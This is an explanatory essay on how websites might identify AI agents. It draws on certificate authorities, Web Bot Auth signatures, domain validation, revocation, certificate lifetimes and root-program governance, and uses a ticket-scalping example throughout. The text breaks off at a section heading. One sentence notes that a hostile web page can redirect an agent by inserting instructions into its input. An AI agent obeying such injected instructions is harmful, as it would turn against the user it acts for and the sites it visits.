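# Certificate authorities and remote attestation as models for identifying AI agents on the web

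## Why websites want to identify agents, and what a trust anchor does

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act on websites for a person or an organisation. It reads pages, fills in forms and sometimes makes payments. The company or person that runs it is its operator. Website owners increasingly want to know which agent is visiting and who is responsible for it, and engineers are building several systems to tell them.

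Two older systems let strangers trust each other online by relying on a few organizations to vouch for them. Certificate authorities (CAs) vouch for websites. When a browser opens an HTTPS page, it relies on a CA's signed statement that it has reached the right site. Hardware makers vouch for devices through remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report about what a machine is running. People have been finding and fixing errors in both systems for years, and the designers of agent identity are borrowing from both.

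### An agent at the ticket office

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her one seat at a concert. The agent opens the ticket seller's website, picks a seat within her budget and tries to pay.

Some ticket companies already have arrangements with AI assistants. Chambers (2026) lists recent ones in *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)*: StubHub in ChatGPT in December 2025 and in Claude the following April, SeatGeek in ChatGPT in March 2026, and Ticketmaster with Google's Gemini in August. Several of these don't handle the purchase itself. In Google's AI Mode, according to Ticketmaster, a fan asks for two standing tickets, sees what is available, and then goes to Ticketmaster's own checkout. At the resale marketplace XP, payment and confirmation now take place inside the chat, as Daniela (2026) announced in *You Can Now Buy Tickets with an AI Agent*. The seller set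 up the connection in all these cases. An agent that arrives at the public website with no prior arrangement is a harder case.

Ticket sellers have good reason to be suspicious of unidentified agents. They often cap the number of seats per buyer, and brokers make money by getting round the cap. The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, alleges that the broker Elite Events used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a limit of six per buyer. Sellers look for verifiable accounts and for unique credit cards, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify an internet connection). According to the complaint, Elite Events met those checks with invented names, thousands of virtual card numbers and proxy services that made purchases seem to come from different places. A larger suit followed in October 2026, alleging that REPS & Co. had bought 18.5 million tickets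 since 2022 by similar means (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*).

The authorities say the brokers in both cases used workers abroad. Those workers would have passed a test for whether a human is at the keyboard, but the seller's problem was that one customer was posing as seventy-five customers.

Automation increases the volume of traffic that websites have to screen. Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, counted 566 million bot attacks a day in late 2025 and reported that Ticketmaster rejects 99.7% of the 25 million sign-up attempts it receives daily. These are the company's own figures, from a statement arguing for new resale laws. If they are accurate, about 75,000 sign-ups a day still get through, and the figures don't show how many of those belong to fans.

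Courts may not help a seller keep agents out. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 a US appeals court vacated it, finding Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user does the accessing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place in September. Rijo adds that no statute lets retailers bar such traffic, which seems too strong, at least for tickets. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, the law behind the Elite Events case, forbids any person to circumvent the technical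 controls that enforce a ticket limit, and using an agent doesn't obviously exempt them. But the woman who wants one seat isn't circumventing those controls, and a seller that wants to treat her agent differently from a broker's has to be able to tell them apart.

### Why the usual signals fail

Browser requests normally carry a User-Agent header, a line of text naming the software that sent them, but the sender can write anything there. Nottingham (2026) calls the header "trivially spoofed" in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a discussion draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Spoofing also harms honest bots, since a website may block a bot's name after an impostor has misused it. Many agents send a misleading header without ill intent, because they drive an ordinary Chrome browser and the header reads "Chrome".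 Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, described this practice when it proposed signed requests in 2025.

IP addresses are harder to fake, and operators can publish the ones they use. But an agent in a rented data centre may share its address with other companies' software, and the cloud provider may change the address next month. Nottingham points out that an operator loses the reputation it has built when it moves to new addresses, and that it can end up on a block list because of a neighbour's behaviour, usually with no explanation and little recourse. If the woman runs her agent on her own laptop, it uses the same home IP address as she does when she shops herself.

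A seller could agree on a password with each operator. That works between two companies that know each other, but Cloudflare points out that a bot visiting the whole web would need a separate password for every site.

Sellers can also watch how a visitor behaves. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a mock website and had seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, book flights, shop and post in a forum, with 1,000 trials for each agent. They recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. The browsers' technical characteristics were of limited use, because several agents looked alike. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement were much more useful. Some agents pasted whole strings of text, or jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. A classifier trained on these traces detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection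 caught one. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on samples from the same seven agents, and Wang and colleagues accept that future agents may behave more like people. Even with a perfect detector of this kind, the seller would learn only which agent was visiting, such as ChatGPT Agent, and not whose money it was spending.

The alternative is for honest agents to prove something about themselves. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which an agent signs its requests and its operator publishes the keys for checking them. Wang and colleagues rightly object that any such scheme is voluntary, so a malicious operator will not take part. Signing can help websites recognize honest agents, but it cannot identify a scalper who sends unsigned requests.

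### Four questions about one agent

Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that websites need different information from an agent depending on why they ask, whether for liability when a purchase goes wrong, better service, security, or the seller's commercial interests. Sometimes they don't need its identity at all. A website overwhelmed by requests, for example, needs to stop them regardless of who is behind them. The ticket seller, though, may be asking any of four questions.

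A website may want to know **who operates the agent**. With a company name, the site knows whom to complain to, slow down or sue. A search engine's crawler collects pages for the company that runs it, so the operator's name is most of what the site needs to know. But an agent, as Cloudflare's *The age of agents* points out, works for the end user, so the operator and the customer are different parties.

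The seller may want to know **what software the agent runs**, but "agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (the model plus its instructions and tools), and the particular process running on a particular machine. The same model could run both a careful shopping assistant and a scalper's tool. A hostile web page can also redirect an agent by inserting new instructions into its input, without changing the model. The seller therefore learns little from the model's name alone.

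For a ticket limit, the most important fact about an agent is whom it acts for. An operator with a million customers could truthfully sign a million purchase requests, and the seller would not know whether they came from a million fans or from one broker with many accounts. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* makes this complaint about Web Bot Auth and prefers x402, a payment protocol in which the user's digital wallet signs the authorisation. That signature shows that the wallet's holder approved the purchase, but not obviously that two wallets belong to two people, and brokers who can obtain thousands of card numbers can presumably obtain wallets too.

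Flanagan has the opposite worry, that services will learn too much. Her example is a traveller whose agent must find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If every service can link the agent's requests to one person, someone can infer both her condition and her job search. The ticket seller doesn't need the buyer's name, only confirmation that she hasn't already bought her limit of six seats.

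The last question is **how the agent will behave**, which no credential can establish. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, likens the web's new identity layer to learning who is knocking without learning whether to open the door. A seller can look at past conduct or make sure that someone is held accountable for bad conduct. Both require an identity that persists between visits, so knowing the operator helps indirectly.

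The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* lists similar questions: which agent is this, who sent it, and did that person authorise what it is trying to do? Authorisation is a useful addition because the woman may well have sent the agent without authorising a $900 seat.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and trust anchors

All the systems that try to answer these questions use the same few cryptographic parts. An operator first generates a key pair, two linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks; working out the private key from the public one is infeasible in practice. To sign a message *m*, the operator computes

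signature = Sign(private key, *m*)

and anyone can then run

Verify(public key, *m*, signature),

which succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature over exactly that message. Change one character of the message and the check fails. (Cloudflare's 2025 proposal at one point has the agent signing with its public key. That is a slip.) An eavesdropper could copy a signed message and send it again, so designers usually put the destination and an expiry time into the part that the operator signs.

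When the check succeeds, the ticket seller knows that the holder of a certain private key signed the request, but not who the holder is. An unidentified key still has some use, because a seller that has seen its holder behave well for a year has reason to keep accepting requests signed with it, whatever IP address they come from. On a first visit there is no such history, and a scalper can generate a new key in a fraction of a second.

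A certificate fills that gap. It is a statement, signed by another party, that a given public key belongs to a given name. The ticket seller is the relying party, the one who must decide whether to accept a claim. It checks the certificate using the issuer's public key, so it needs a reason to trust that key. Another party may vouch for the issuer with a second certificate, but then the relying party needs a reason to trust that party's key too. The chain has to end at a trust anchor, a key or body that the relying party accepts without further proof and from which it derives its trust in the others.

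Somebody decides which trust anchors to put on a list, and no calculation can establish that they deserve to be there. When the woman opens the ticket site in her browser, the browser is the relying party, and the trust anchors are CA keys that the maker of her browser or operating system has approved. In attestation, the trust anchor is usually a hardware maker's key, and the signed claim is about software instead of a name. When her agent calls the ticket site, the site is the relying party, and nobody has settled whose keys should be its trust anchors.

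Taking the trust anchor on faith lets the seller deal with operators it has never met without investigating each one. But the seller is also exposed to the anchor's mistakes. If an issuer certifies the wrong key, the signatures still verify, and every relying party that accepts the trust anchor accepts the wrong key too. Cryptography can't protect against this, so CAs and hardware makers need supervision.

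### What "open" can mean

Almost everyone who proposes a system for agents calls it open, but they mean different things. "Open" can mean that anyone can read the standard, that anyone can check a claim made under it, that anyone can become a vouching party, that anyone can obtain a credential, or that outsiders can influence the rules.

Passports show that a public format doesn't guarantee that anyone can issue or get a credential. Anyone with the right reader and the issuing states' public keys can check the signature in a passport's chip. But only states and a few international bodies can issue passports, and a stateless person may be unable to get one.

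Web Bot Auth has a similar split. Anyone can read the draft, any operator can generate a key, and any website can fetch an operator's public key and check a signature. Anyone can also join the IETF's discussions, although the draft's two authors work for Cloudflare and Google, and a hobbyist may not have time to follow along. But a ticket seller doesn't have to accept a valid signature. It can reject any operator missing from its admission list (the agents it has decided to recognise), and one company may compile that list for thousands of sites. Cloudflare has written that it wants an "open curation ecosystem" for such lists, modelled on the shared lists of IP addresses that site owners already use. That would let more parties vouch for agents, but a small operator could still be missing from all the important lists.

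### Five questions for every system

The word "open" is therefore too vague for comparing systems. Five narrower questions allow a better comparison, and they apply equally to a CA, a chip maker and a list of approved agents.

1. **Who may become a trust anchor?** There may be published criteria, or one company may simply choose.
2. **What exactly does it vouch for?** A statement that a key belongs to a company leaves the ticket seller ignorant of how many seats the customer has already bought.
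3. **How do its errors come to light?** A wrongly issued credential looks valid to the relying party, so somebody else has to be in a position to notice.
4. **Who can remove it?** Removal also hurts everyone who holds a credential from that trust anchor, which gives whoever decides a reason to hesitate.
5. **What happens to those nobody vouches for?** A site may serve them normally, slow them down, set them a puzzle or turn them away.

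The last question is the most political. Two of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open-source programs that anyone can download, so the operator may be one person without a company. Nottingham reports that some people in the standards discussion fear that once bots can be authenticated, all bots might have to be, which would make new ones harder to introduce and push the market towards a few large operators. They are also concerned about people who browse with accessibility tools or agents of their own choosing. If the woman buying the concert ticket depends on such a tool because of a disability, she can't use a site that blocks every unvouched agent. Others in the discussion think websites are entitled to the extra control that authentication would give them, given how much bot traffic they now carry.

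## How a certificate authority vouches for a website

The ticket seller's website also has to identify itself. Before anyone could open it over HTTPS, the seller had to get a certificate for its domain name from a CA. Two programs can now complete this process quickly, without anyone at the CA looking at the request.

### Proving control of a name

The programs follow the ACME protocol, which Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues set out in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (2019). Suppose the seller wants a certificate for tickets.example.

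1. The seller's server runs a small program, the ACME client. It generates a key pair for an account with the CA and signs its messages to the CA with the private key.
2. The client sends an order that names tickets.example.
3. The CA replies with a challenge, which includes a random token too long for anyone to guess.
4. The client puts a file on the web server, at an address that ends in the token. The file's content is

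   token + "." + hash(account's public key),

   where the hash is a short fingerprint of the key.
5. The CA looks up tickets.example, fetches the file and compares it with the text it expected.
6. The client sends a signing request containing the public key that the website itself will use, which is separate from the account key.
7. The CA signs a certificate that binds this key to tickets.example, and the client downloads and installs it.

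Anyone can request a certificate for tickets.example, but a fraudster can't put a file on the seller's server. The hash ties the file to one account, so a fraudster can't pass the challenge using a file that the seller's client put there. The seller can also pass the challenge by publishing a hash of the same text in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. Only someone who controls a domain should be able to edit its DNS entries.

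The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, lists the permitted checks in its *Latest Baseline Requirements*. CAs may no longer rely on faxes, text messages or letters. They must stop using phone calls in March 2027 and email in March 2028, which will leave mostly checks that software can run alone.

The fetch in step 5 is a weak point, because the CA's request travels over the public internet. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which addresses they can reach. An attacker who announces a false route can divert the CA's request to another machine, which then serves the expected file. A false route often affects only part of the internet, so CAs now repeat the check from several places. Since 15 June 2026 a CA has needed at least four remote locations besides its main one, all at least 500 km apart, and it may not issue if more than one of the four gets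 a different result. An attacker therefore has to divert the requests from the main location and three others at the same time. The minimum rises to five remote locations on 15 December 2026, still with one differing result allowed. Repeating the check doesn't help if the attacker has broken into the seller's server or its DNS account, because every location then receives the same wrong answer.

The CA must also check the DNS for a CAA record, which a domain's owner can use to limit which CAs may issue certificates for the domain. CAs normally also add new certificates to public logs so that the owner can spot any it didn't request.

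### Following the chain to a root

When a browser connects, the seller's server sends the certificate, and the browser must decide whether to accept it. The browser already holds the CA's root certificate, which contains a public key that serves as a trust anchor. The root key rarely signs a website's certificate directly. The Forum's rules require a person to give a deliberate command each time a root key signs, so a CA that issues certificates automatically uses its root key to certify an intermediate CA, whose key then signs the certificates of websites.

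The server therefore sends its own certificate followed by the intermediate's. The browser checks that the name in the site's certificate matches the address it is visiting and that the certificate hasn't expired. Then it checks two signatures:

Verify(intermediate's public key, site's certificate, signature)

Verify(root's public key, intermediate's certificate, signature)

The browser also checks that the intermediate's certificate allows it to issue other certificates. Without that check, the ticket seller could use its own key to sign a certificate for a bank. Finally, the server has to sign part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key, because certificates are public and anyone could present a copy of the seller's.

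The server can leave out the root certificate, since the browser must have its own copy for the check to mean anything. A new root is therefore hard to introduce, because older browsers don't have it. Let's Encrypt, a free CA, recently created two new roots and six new intermediates, and scheduled its default switch to them for 13 May 2026. It signed the new roots with its older ones, a practice called cross-signing, so a browser that has only an old root can follow the chain one step further to a key it trusts. A CA with no established root would need a competitor to cross-sign its new one.

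### What the certificate claims

A certificate obtained in this way is domain-validated (DV). The CA claims that whoever requested it controlled tickets.example when the CA checked. The formal warranty in the Forum's rules is weaker. In it, the CA promises that it had a procedure for checking control of the name or the right to use it, followed that procedure, and described it accurately in its published policies.

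The CA doesn't have to find out who the applicant is, and it doesn't check whether the seller is honest, whether its engineers protect card numbers, or whether the tickets exist. A fraudster who registers tlckets.example, with an "l" in place of the "i", controls that name and can get a certificate for it.

The CA's check can also be older than the certificate's date suggests. Under the limits in force since March 2026, a CA may reuse a completed check for 200 days, and the certificate may last another 200. A browser could therefore rely on evidence up to 400 days old. If the seller has let the domain lapse in that time and someone else has bought it, the seller still holds a working certificate for the new owner's domain. In *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the Forum gave this drift between certificates and reality as a main reason for tightening both limits. By March 2029 they will be 10 and 47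 days, so the evidence will be at most 57 days old.

### Extended validation and the company name

CAs have also sold extended validation (EV) certificates, which make a broader claim. EV dates from 2007, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019), and requires the CA to verify that the applicant is a genuine legal entity with a physical and business presence. Browsers marked EV sites prominently, by turning the address bar green or showing the company's name beside the address. A bank's customer was supposed to notice when an imitation site lacked the bank's name.

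An early test found no sign that EV displays helped people spot fraudulent websites. For *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues asked 27 people to classify 12 websites as real or fraudulent. One group saw EV displays after reading the browser's help file about them, another saw them without explanation, and a control group saw none. Some of the fraudulent pages contained a picture of a browser window with a fake green address bar, and participants accepted these pages as legitimate 63% of the time. The group with unexplained EV displays did about as well as the control group, and none of its members reported using the colour. People who had read the help file accepted more pages, both real and fake, apparently because they expected the browser to warn them about every fraud. With 27 participants, the study could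 have missed a modest benefit.

Google later ran a much larger test on ordinary Chrome users, reported in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019). For two weeks, it removed the EV display for 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who kept it, with millions of people in each group. If people relied on the display, they should have hesitated when it disappeared. Users submitted forms on EV pages at a rate of 43.45% with the display and 43.49% without it. They accepted 55.5% of the browser's offers to fill in a credit card number with the display and 55.9% without it. The clearest difference was in how often users clicked the display to open an information panel. They did so on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% when there was only a padlock to click. People without the display also made fewer visits to one of the twenty most popular EV sites, but Thompson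 and colleagues otherwise found little effect.

The experiment used real sites, so it simulated only an attack in which everything except the EV display looks right. A missing company name might still make someone look more closely at an obviously wrong address. Thompson and colleagues tested another kind of attack in a survey, showing 1,242 people in the US and UK a PayPal or HSBC login page. Some versions had the wrong country code next to the company's name, as would happen if a fraudster registered a company with the same name abroad. People felt about equally comfortable logging in to all the versions, and at most 8% in any group mentioned the country code.

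The problem goes beyond EV. In the eye-tracking study *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015), participants caught only 53% of phishing sites even when asked to look for them.

Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Google announced in August 2019 that Chrome 77 would move the name into a panel behind the padlock, and Mozilla planned to remove it from Firefox 70 that October, as Hunt reported in *Extended Validation Certificates are Really, Really Dead*. In *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, Google concedes that no single study proves displaying the name is useless, but argues that the research as a whole doesn't justify showing it so prominently.

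Sectigo's *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator* argues for keeping the indicator. Sectigo, a CA with a commercial interest in EV, cites research in which EV certificates made up 7% of certificates on benign sites but only 0.4% of those on phishing sites. Phishers therefore seldom use EV, and its cost and paperwork would be enough to explain why. The indicator would protect users only if they turned away from sites without it, and Google's experiment suggests that they don't.

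The narrower claim, that a certificate's holder controls the domain, won largely because users don't have to check it themselves. A browser can compare the domain name in a certificate with the one it is visiting and warn the user if they differ. It can't do the same with a legal name, because the user hasn't specified which company they mean to reach. When Thompson and colleagues wrote, the certificate for mint.com, a personal finance site, named Intuit Inc., which many of its customers may not have recognized. Checking a company's papers also took days or weeks, whereas software can check control of a domain automatically.

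Human inattention would matter less for agents, because a ticket seller's software would detect a missing company name in an agent's certificate. The seller would still have to specify which companies the software should accept, and two companies in different countries can have the same name.

### Why revocation worked badly

A certificate can become unsafe long before it expires, for example if a thief copies the ticket seller's private key. If the thief can also divert customers' traffic, perhaps by running a public Wi-Fi network, the customers' browsers will accept the thief's machine as tickets.example. The Forum's rules give a CA 24 hours to revoke most certificates once it has evidence that someone has stolen the key, but revocation protects customers only after their browsers learn of it.

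A CA can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), which browsers or their makers download, or it can answer queries about individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). With OCSP, the browser contacts the CA while the page is loading. This slows loading, since one page may draw on dozens of domains, and it tells the CA which sites a person is visiting. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, pointed out in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that a CA could be legally ordered to collect this information even if it normally kept none.

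OCSP also does little against a determined attacker. Most software that uses it "fails open", as ISRG puts it, meaning the connection goes ahead if no answer arrives. A thief who can divert a customer's traffic can probably block the OCSP query too.

Engineers tried to fix some of this with stapling, in which the website fetches the CA's signed answer and sends it along with the certificate, so the CA learns nothing about visitors. But a thief's server can omit the answer, and the browser will detect the omission only if the certificate requires an answer. According to heise online's *Schedule published*, stapling never caught on with browser makers.

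Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in its certificates on 7 May 2025 and shut the service down on 6 August. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so the last ones with an OCSP address had just expired. It now publishes only CRLs, which don't reveal anyone's browsing. CRLs still depend on CAs revoking certificates on time, and the Forum acknowledged in its 2025 ballot that CAs sometimes fail to do this even when they know exactly which certificates they must revoke.

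### Letting certificates expire

A browser can tell that a certificate has expired by comparing its end date with the browser's own clock, without a message from the CA. The Forum has therefore cut the maximum lifetime repeatedly. Its first rules, in force from 2012, allowed 60 months. *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025) reports that Apple imposed a limit of 398 days in 2020 after CAs had refused to accept shorter lifetimes voluntarily. Apple also proposed the current schedule, which passed in April 2025 with no votes against.

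The table shows how much longer the thief can use the stolen key if revocation never reaches the customers' browsers.

| Certificate lifetime | Where it applies | Key stolen on the day of issue | Key stolen halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Maximum until March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 200 days | Maximum since 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 100 days | Maximum from 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
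| 90 days | Let's Encrypt's default | 90 days | 45 days |
| 47 days | Maximum from 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| 160 hours | Let's Encrypt's short-lived option | 6 days 16 hours | 3 days 8 hours |

The 160-hour certificates became generally available in January 2026 (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). The Forum's rules don't require CAs to revoke certificates this short-lived. Expiry stops a thief from using a stolen key to impersonate the website even if nobody notices the theft, whereas a CA can't revoke the certificate until someone does.

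These figures hold only if the seller generates a new key pair each time it renews the certificate. If it keeps the old pair, the thief can use the stolen key with the new certificate, which the server sends to every visitor, so the shorter lifetime doesn't help. A thief who still has access to the server can also pass the ACME challenge and obtain a new certificate.

Sites also have to renew short-lived certificates often, at least eight times a year for 47-day certificates and about 55 times for 160-hour ones. In informal tests before ACME, Barnes and colleagues found that webmasters often needed one to three hours to obtain and install a certificate by hand. At that rate, a site using 160-hour certificates would need 55 to 165 hours of work a year. Automation makes frequent renewal practical, but a fault in the renewal software can take a site offline within a week. McPherrin accepts that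 many site owners aren't ready for that, and Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the short-lived certificates its default.

### Free certificates from a closed set of issuers

Let's Encrypt has offered free certificates since it launched in 2015. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that it chose a 90-day lifetime to push site owners towards automation while still allowing them to renew by hand. In July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, and it plans to reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028. Helme's *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* called Let's Encrypt the largest CA by number of certificates issued, "by quite a considerable margin".

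Becoming a CA that browsers trust is still difficult, and only 30 CAs voted on the 2025 schedule, but getting a certificate from one has become easy. An applicant to Let's Encrypt needs a domain name and either a server or access to the domain's DNS records, but doesn't need a company, a reputation or anyone's approval. By contrast, when Jackson and colleagues ran their study, individuals and sole proprietors couldn't get an EV certificate. A small group of CAs can serve almost everyone because control of a domain is easy to check and the CA doesn't have to judge the applicant.

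Fraudsters also benefit from this openness. In the research that Sectigo cites, Let's Encrypt issued 34% of the certificates on phishing sites and 17% of those on benign ones. Most of the phishing sites' certificates were probably correct, since the phishers did control the domain names they had registered. The ticket office would have the same problem, because a broker with seventy-five accounts could register seventy-five domain names and get a valid certificate for each.

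## Who decides which certificate authorities count

The ticket seller can get a certificate quickly, but a new CA that wants Firefox to accept its certificates typically waits up to two years.

The makers of browsers and operating systems keep lists of approved root certificates, called root stores, and run root programs to choose, supervise and remove the CAs on them. The programs that matter most on the web belong to Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft. If one of them leaves a CA out, people using that company's software can get warnings on websites that use the CA's certificates. A CA that sells to ordinary websites therefore needs all four to accept it, or a cross-signature from a CA that they already accept.

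### How a CA gets in

In its *CA/Application Process*, Mozilla first asks a CA to consider whether it needs its own root, since it could instead run an intermediate CA under a root that browsers already trust. Mozilla decides whether to include a root based on the risk to typical users, and a new applicant has to explain in writing why its root is worth that risk.

The applicant must also pass an audit. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), a CA needs at least one complete audit before it applies and another every year afterwards, with no gaps in coverage. The auditor uses either the WebTrust criteria, which come from the accountancy profession, or the standards of ETSI, a European standards body. Google accepts ETSI audits only at its discretion.

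CAs pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* criticizes the usual reports for revealing little about which controls the auditor tested, or how. For audit periods starting from July 2027, Mozilla will require CAs to obtain a more detailed report that lists the controls, the tests and any failures. It expects to read these reports only when it has a reason to, such as after an incident. Audits still find problems. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 75 compliance incidents, of which 19 were audit findings, the largest category.

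Several root programs share the Common CA Database (CCADB). Any CA that wants a place in a participating root store must disclose certain information there and keep it up to date (CCADB, 2026). Mozilla also requires everything an applicant submits to be public.

Once someone at Mozilla or another participating root program confirms that the file is complete, a six-week discussion begins on a public mailing list. Anyone can raise a concern, and the CA has to answer. In *Public Discussion of SSL.com CA Inclusion Request*, one participant criticised SSL.com for its lack of urgency in dealing with weak keys. Mozilla then announces whether it intends to approve the request and allows one more week for objections. If it approves, its engineers add the root to the software library that Firefox uses, usually in a batch about every three months, and the CA checks the result in a test version of the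 browser.

The public part therefore takes about seven weeks if nobody objects, and most of the waiting seems to come earlier. Of the 30 requests that Wilson listed in March 2026, 25 were at the stages where the CA supplies information or a root program verifies it, and only one was under public discussion. Some of the 30 may come from established CAs, which go through the same process for each new root.

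Root programs share the discussion of an application, but each decides independently and on its own timeline, as CCADB tells applicants. A CA can also lose its place in the queue if Google updates its policy while still verifying the application, because the CA then has to review the new version and resubmit. Google published three versions of the policy between February 2025 and February 2026.

The resulting lists are short. Mozilla's program contained 144 CAs in August 2023, according to the IETF's *TLS Trust Anchor Identifiers* (2024). That figure probably counts roots, so a company with several roots would be counted more than once. In March 2026 Mozilla was preparing to remove 13 roots and to stop trusting another 11 for websites. Google will allow each CA owner only two roots in Chrome from September 2027, with temporary exceptions.

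### Many programs, few lists

Browsers check certificates, and so do email programs, phone apps and servers. Most developers of this other software don't run a root program. In *Tracing Your Roots*, Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021) studied whose lists these developers use. They took the 200 most common User-Agent headers from ten minutes of traffic at a large content delivery network, a company that serves web pages for many sites. They identified the root store behind 77% of these clients and compared the stores' contents over time.

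Nearly all the stores came from three root programs. Android, the main Linux distributions and the programming platform NodeJS had copied Mozilla's list, sometimes with changes. A fourth independent program, for the Java programming language, served none of the 200 clients.

| Root program | Share of the 200 clients | Average number of roots | Average number of expired roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 34% | 122 | 1.2 |
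| Apple | 23% | 153 | 2.9 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 247 | 9.9 |
| Java | 0% | 89 | 1.3 |

The shares count versions of software, not people, and ten minutes at one company is a small sample. They are also out of date, because Chrome then generally used the operating system's root store and now has its own, which makes four important programs instead of three. Eighty-six of the 200 clients were Chrome on Android, Windows or macOS. If all of those now use Google's list, Google's share by the same count is 43%, larger than Mozilla's or any other share in the 2021 table.

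Copying also extends Mozilla's decisions to people Mozilla never agreed to serve. Mozilla warns other developers that it doesn't promise to consider their users' needs and that they have to follow its changes themselves, which many do slowly. Ma and colleagues found some copies almost two years behind the original. Amazon's version of Linux was, on average, more than four significant updates behind.

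### How the CA/Browser Forum votes

Root programs start from a common set of minimum rules for how CAs check domains and protect their keys. Members of the CA/Browser Forum amend these rules, called the Baseline Requirements, by ballot. Voting members are either certificate issuers, which are CAs, or "certificate consumers", which are companies whose software relies on certificates, mainly browser makers. Neither the ticket seller nor its customers have a vote.

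To pass, a ballot needs at least two-thirds of the issuers' votes and at least 50% plus one of the browser makers' votes, with at least one yes vote from each group. Turnout must also exceed half the number of active members, which the Forum calculates from attendance at its last three meetings. Abstentions count towards turnout but not towards the voting thresholds.

The 2025 ballot that will bring certificate lifetimes down to 47 days shows how this works. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed it, and people from Sectigo, Google and Mozilla endorsed it. Discussion opened on 28 January and voting ran from 4 to 11 April. The CA/Browser Forum recorded these votes:

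| Class | Yes | No | Abstained | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate issuers | 25 | 0 | 5 | Two-thirds of yes and no votes |
| Browser makers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% plus one |

The four browser makers were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. With 34 members taking part, the ballot easily met its quorum of 16.

Six years earlier, most voting issuers had opposed an attempt to shorten certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) failed with 11 issuers in favour, 20 against and two abstaining. Apple then imposed its 398-day limit, which CAs had to meet for Safari to accept their certificates. The Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020), entitled "Browser Alignment", passed in July 2020 with 15 issuers in favour and four against. By 2025 the 398-day limit was part of the Forum's own rules.

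Six of the CAs that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes in 2025. Three more, Entrust, SECOM and TWCA, moved from no to abstaining. They may have changed their minds on the merits, since the new schedule ran until 2029 and left room for changes. But they also had good reason to expect that browser makers would shorten certificate lifetimes anyway, in which case a negotiated schedule was better than an imposed one. We can't tell from the votes how much each reason mattered.

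### Why browser makers have the last word

Issuers can veto a ballot if more than a third of their votes go against it, as happened in 2019. But this veto only stops the Forum from changing the shared minimum requirements. The Forum can't add a root to a browser or remove one, or prevent a browser maker from requiring more than the minimum.

Google makes decisions about Chrome at its "sole discretion" and has added many requirements of its own. It limits each owner to two roots, is removing roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, and from March 2027 will require CAs to support automated issuance for every type of website certificate they offer. Mozilla likewise gives its own policy precedence over conflicting requirements. Google acknowledges that no single organization can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements, but it judges each breach case by case, so it can choose how severely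 to respond.

Browser makers have power over CAs because a CA usually depends on them more than they depend on it. A CA that Chrome rejects can sell few certificates, because no ticket office wants one that scares away Chrome users. Rejecting a small CA inconveniences only the people who visit sites that use it, and those sites can buy certificates elsewhere. Rejecting a CA as large as Let's Encrypt would disrupt much of the web, so browser makers have less power over it.

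Very few browser makers may take part in a decision. On the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC095v3* (2026), a set of routine corrections, 24 certificate issuers voted but only two browser makers did, Apple and Mozilla. Either browser maker could have blocked the ballot by voting no.

Root stores are defaults, and an employer can add its own CA to its staff's computers without a root program's approval. This option doesn't help the ticket seller, because it can't realistically ask everyone who wants a concert ticket to install a new root before buying one.

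### Who gave them the job?

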